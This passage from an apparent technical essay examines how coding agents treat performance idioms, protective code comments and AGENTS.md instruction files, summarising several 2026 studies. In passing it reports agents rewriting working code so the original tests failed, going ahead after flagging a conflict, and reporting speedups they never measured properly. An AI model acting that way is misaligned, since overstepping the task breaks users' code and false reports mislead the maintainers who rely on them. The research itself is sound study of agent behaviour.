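An agent clearing out unused fields would probably delete the 56 bytes in the C structure, especially given the field's name. The Rust version has no unused field because `CachePadded`, from the crossbeam library, adds the padding, and the reason for it is clear from the type's name.

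Clear names don't always protect code either. `__read_mostly` is a fairly clear name, but the `event_hash` patch still removed it. Putting an idiom into a function with a descriptive name can also do damage. In one of the tests on cryptographic code, moving a mask into its own function caused a timing leak. Sometimes the marker is redundant, and the kernel's documentation recommends removing `__read_mostly` from constants because the program never writes to them.

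### Experiments on comments

No one seems to have published an experiment in which agents clean up the same performance idiom with and without a protective comment. The closest evidence comes from other tasks.

*On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) tested whether comments help models repair code. Adding comments to the test programs raised the share of bugs for which DeepSeek-Coder wrote exactly the expected fix from 5.57% to 7.90%. For a version of the model trained on commented code, the share rose from 5.09% to 12.77%. These success rates are far below those of current agents, but the increases show that a model can use information in a comment when it edits the code.

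The information in a comment has to be correct. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put a stronger model's comments at the top of another model's program. The comments helped only if they described a correct solution, even though the wrong ones had the same form.

False comments can also do harm. *CodeCrash* (2025) tested models on programs with plausible but misleading comments, including some that called a variable useless, and found that the models' reasoning about code was fragile. Such a comment would be particularly harmful beside the dummy assignment in constant-time code, because that assignment already looks useless.

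How often agents delete or contradict comments is unknown. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) studies mismatches between agents' code changes and their descriptions of those changes, but it doesn't cover comments in the code itself. Researchers could count the deletions fairly easily by searching agents' commits for deleted comments that contain words such as "because", "faster" or "barrier", then checking whether the code they explained was still there.

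### Whether agents follow instruction files

Many projects also keep a file of instructions, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,053 instructions from such files against commits that agents had made while the instructions were in force. On average, the agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. Few instructions were near that average, because agents followed 54.4% of them every time and 37.3% never.

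These figures are rough because half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and a model wrote the scripts that checked compliance. One of the researchers reviewed a sample of the scripts and found that 71.3% tested the right thing. Only 37 of the 8,726 explicit, actionable instructions were about performance. Nine of those could be tested, which is too few to show whether agents treat them differently from other instructions.

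The wording of an instruction can matter a great deal. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added a single rule to the instruction files of 86 Python tasks, requiring a marker comment in every function the agent added or changed. They tried four wordings and counted the sessions in which the agent marked every function:

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
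|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ("Add the comment…") | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Conditional ("If you add or modify…") | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify…") | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed below 1.5% with every wording. Even 78.0% compliance is low for a rule that protects something important. If every session had that chance of complying, the chance that ten in a row would comply is about 8%, and at 64.2% it is about 1%.

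Giving a reason didn't help the two Claude models, and it seems to have hurt Sonnet 5. Reasons can still be useful in a protective comment, though. Adding a marker takes no judgement, but an agent can't decide whether a mask is still worth keeping without knowing what it's for. Tsuchida and colleagues also tried only one sentence of each kind, so some of the differences may come from those particular sentences.

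The instruction "If the code is performance-critical, do not simplify it" combines the two wordings that Sonnet 5 followed least. A direct instruction such as "Run `make bench` after every edit in `src/codec` and report the result" may work better, and it doesn't require the agent to decide whether the code is performance-critical.

Agents can also follow the instructions in these files when the existing code contradicts them. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another, for example `print` in the file and `logging` in the code. They then asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also rewrote the existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those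 the project's original tests then failed.

Xu and Wu's explanation is that the model receives the file as an instruction but the code as output from a file-reading tool, and models learn to give tool output lower priority as a defence against malicious text. Their experiment didn't involve comments, but comments reach the model in the same tool output as the code. If AGENTS.md contains an instruction to write simple, idiomatic code and the hot path contains a comment with an instruction to keep a mask, the agent may well follow AGENTS.md.

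The same explanation suggests that an explicit instruction could help. When Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, giving existing code priority over documentation, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting working code. A project could add a similar instruction for its protective comments, though nobody has tested this one: "Keep the form of code marked `PERF:` and run the benchmark named there after each edit."

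The details of each idiom belong in a comment beside the code, where anyone who changes the code will see the comment and can update it. A weaker reason to keep them out of the main instruction file is that narrow rules there may compete for attention with more important ones, as *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) warns. That concern may be overstated, because a controlled experiment, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), found that the file's length and the rule's position in it made no difference to adherence.

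Projects also write rules that their own code breaks. Almost one in five of the architectural rules examined in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) were already broken when they were written. An agent then sees both the rule and many counterexamples. Turning the rule into an automatic check exposes such conflicts early. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that turns instruction files into checks and reports each violation to the agent, with its location and a suggested fix. The rule has to be specific enough for such a tool to check, like "use `READ_ONCE` for this field" rather than "keep fast code fast".

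### Simplifier prompts that exempt fast code

Some simplifier prompts exempt performance-critical code. SkillsMP's prompt does so if the simpler version "would be measurably slower." An agent can't know that without writing the simpler version and timing it. The prompt includes running the tests after each change but doesn't mention a benchmark at that step, and none of its four questions for comparing the result with the original is about speed.

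SpecWeave's simplifier prompt has a broader exemption, a warning that small optimisations may look complex but serve a purpose. But it also tells the agent to replace "clever tricks" with "obvious solutions" and to work on recently changed code without being asked. A bit hack in a hot path is both an optimisation and a clever trick, so the outcome depends on which description the agent applies first.

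Exemptions like these work best for code that is obviously optimised, which needs them least. An agent will recognise a page of vector instructions, or a function called `fast_copy` with a benchmark beside it. It has far fewer clues to the purpose of `hash & (size - 1)`, an extra field in a structure, or one read barrier after a wait, because the reason for such a line is often outside the file. Language models also couldn't reliably tell from Java code which refactorings raised energy use, so there is little reason to expect them to recognise slow rewrites by reading the code.

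A prompt can avoid the problem by making caution the default. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the built-in prompts of eleven coding agents. Six of these prompts limit work beyond the user's request. Mistral Vibe's prompt includes the warning that "redundant-looking code may be load-bearing", which applies even if the agent doesn't know what the code is for. Claude Code's prompt has an instruction not to refactor beyond what the user asked for. OpenAI dropped comparable rules from Codex's newer prompts, possibly because newer models need them less.

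None of these rules fully covers a request to simplify a file, because then the user has asked for the refactoring. SkillsMP's prompt has a better safeguard for that case. Before simplifying anything, the agent must look up the code's history and work out why someone might have written it that way, possibly for performance. If it can't tell why, it must read more first. This works only if someone recorded the reason. The history of the `event_hash` table, for example, wouldn't explain the missing marker.

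### Stale comments and bad excuses

The usual objection to long comments is that they go out of date. This is a serious problem for agents, which may keep following old text even after noticing the conflict. Claude Code pointed out the mismatch in 79 of Xu and Wu's 80 runs without the extra sentence, but in those runs it still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices. A protective comment can also become outdated when the compiler improves or the data changes.

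Dates and benchmark commands limit the damage from outdated measurements, because an agent can repeat a measurement instead of trusting it. The project can also rerun every benchmark named in a `PERF:` comment whenever it changes compilers. Each benchmark should time both the simple and optimized versions, since the simple version may now be at least as fast as a mask, even if the mask hasn't slowed down.

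Comments can also keep useless code in place. In 2000, a programmer who read "unrolled by hand for speed" above a Duff's device in XFree86 might have left it there, although removing the devices made XFree86 smaller and faster. But useless code can also survive without a comment, because programmers are afraid to delete code they don't understand.

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found evidence of this in instruction files. In 1,867 repositories, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and only 0.9% had a recorded reason. Chakrabarti then had models maintain a set of instructions through 51 rounds of feedback. Without comments, the final set was 211.3% larger than a known reference set. When the models could record why they had added each instruction and read those notes later, the final set was only 1.4% larger than the reference and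 met just as many of the hidden requirements. Code differs from a list of instructions, but the result supports giving the reason in a code comment, so that a later maintainer can see when it no longer applies.

A long comment can also be an excuse for bad code, which is why Bun's reviewing agents rejected workarounds that needed a paragraph of justification. But a comment's length is a poor test of whether a performance idiom is needed. A better test is to replace the odd code with the simple version and run the check named in the comment. If the check still passes, either the check is too weak or the odd code isn't needed, and someone should find out which. This test matters most for comments written by agents, because agents sometimes report speedups they never measured properly.

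Comments can't fully make up for clumsy code. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents' work on cleaner and messier versions of the same projects. The agents needed less effort on the cleaner code, even after the researchers had evened out the comments. This is a good reason to simplify any code that doesn't need its odd form.

### When to edit, measure or ask

The right action depends on what the odd code affects and whether the agent can check it:

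| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| Both versions compile to the same machine code in every build the project ships | edit |
| Only speed is at stake, and the agent has realistic data and the right hardware | measure, then edit if the simple version is as fast |
| Only speed is at stake, but the agent lacks the data or hardware | ask |
| The code may protect a secret, order memory accesses or control a device | ask, unless a specialised check covers it |

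The last row takes precedence over the first, because removing a `READ_ONCE` may leave the current machine code unchanged but still allow the next compiler version to break the program.

A question should be specific enough for a maintainer to answer quickly. For example, the agent could ask, "Do these values arrive in random order in production?" The answer would determine whether the mask in `sum_large` is worth timing. A broad question such as "Can I simplify this function?" leaves the maintainer to work out the whole problem. For a barrier, the agent could name the two memory accesses that the barrier seems to order and ask what else keeps them in order.

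Agents don't often ask for a concrete goal when someone keeps requesting more cleanup. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, had five models refactor 60 small Java programs that were already fairly clean. A simulated user asked each agent to refactor the same program ten times without naming a target. The agents left the code unchanged after only 454 of the 3,000 requests, including 275 where they asked for a concrete goal. Most of the improvement in code quality came from the first pass. The study deliberately made the user unrealistically persistent, but a simplifier that runs before every commit can repeat the request just as often. Limiting it to one pass over newly changed code would lose little of the improvement.

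An agent working unattended has nobody to ask, so it should leave the code as it is and put its question in the pull request. The instruction has to require both, because an agent may report a problem and go ahead anyway, as Claude Code did in Xu and Wu's experiment.
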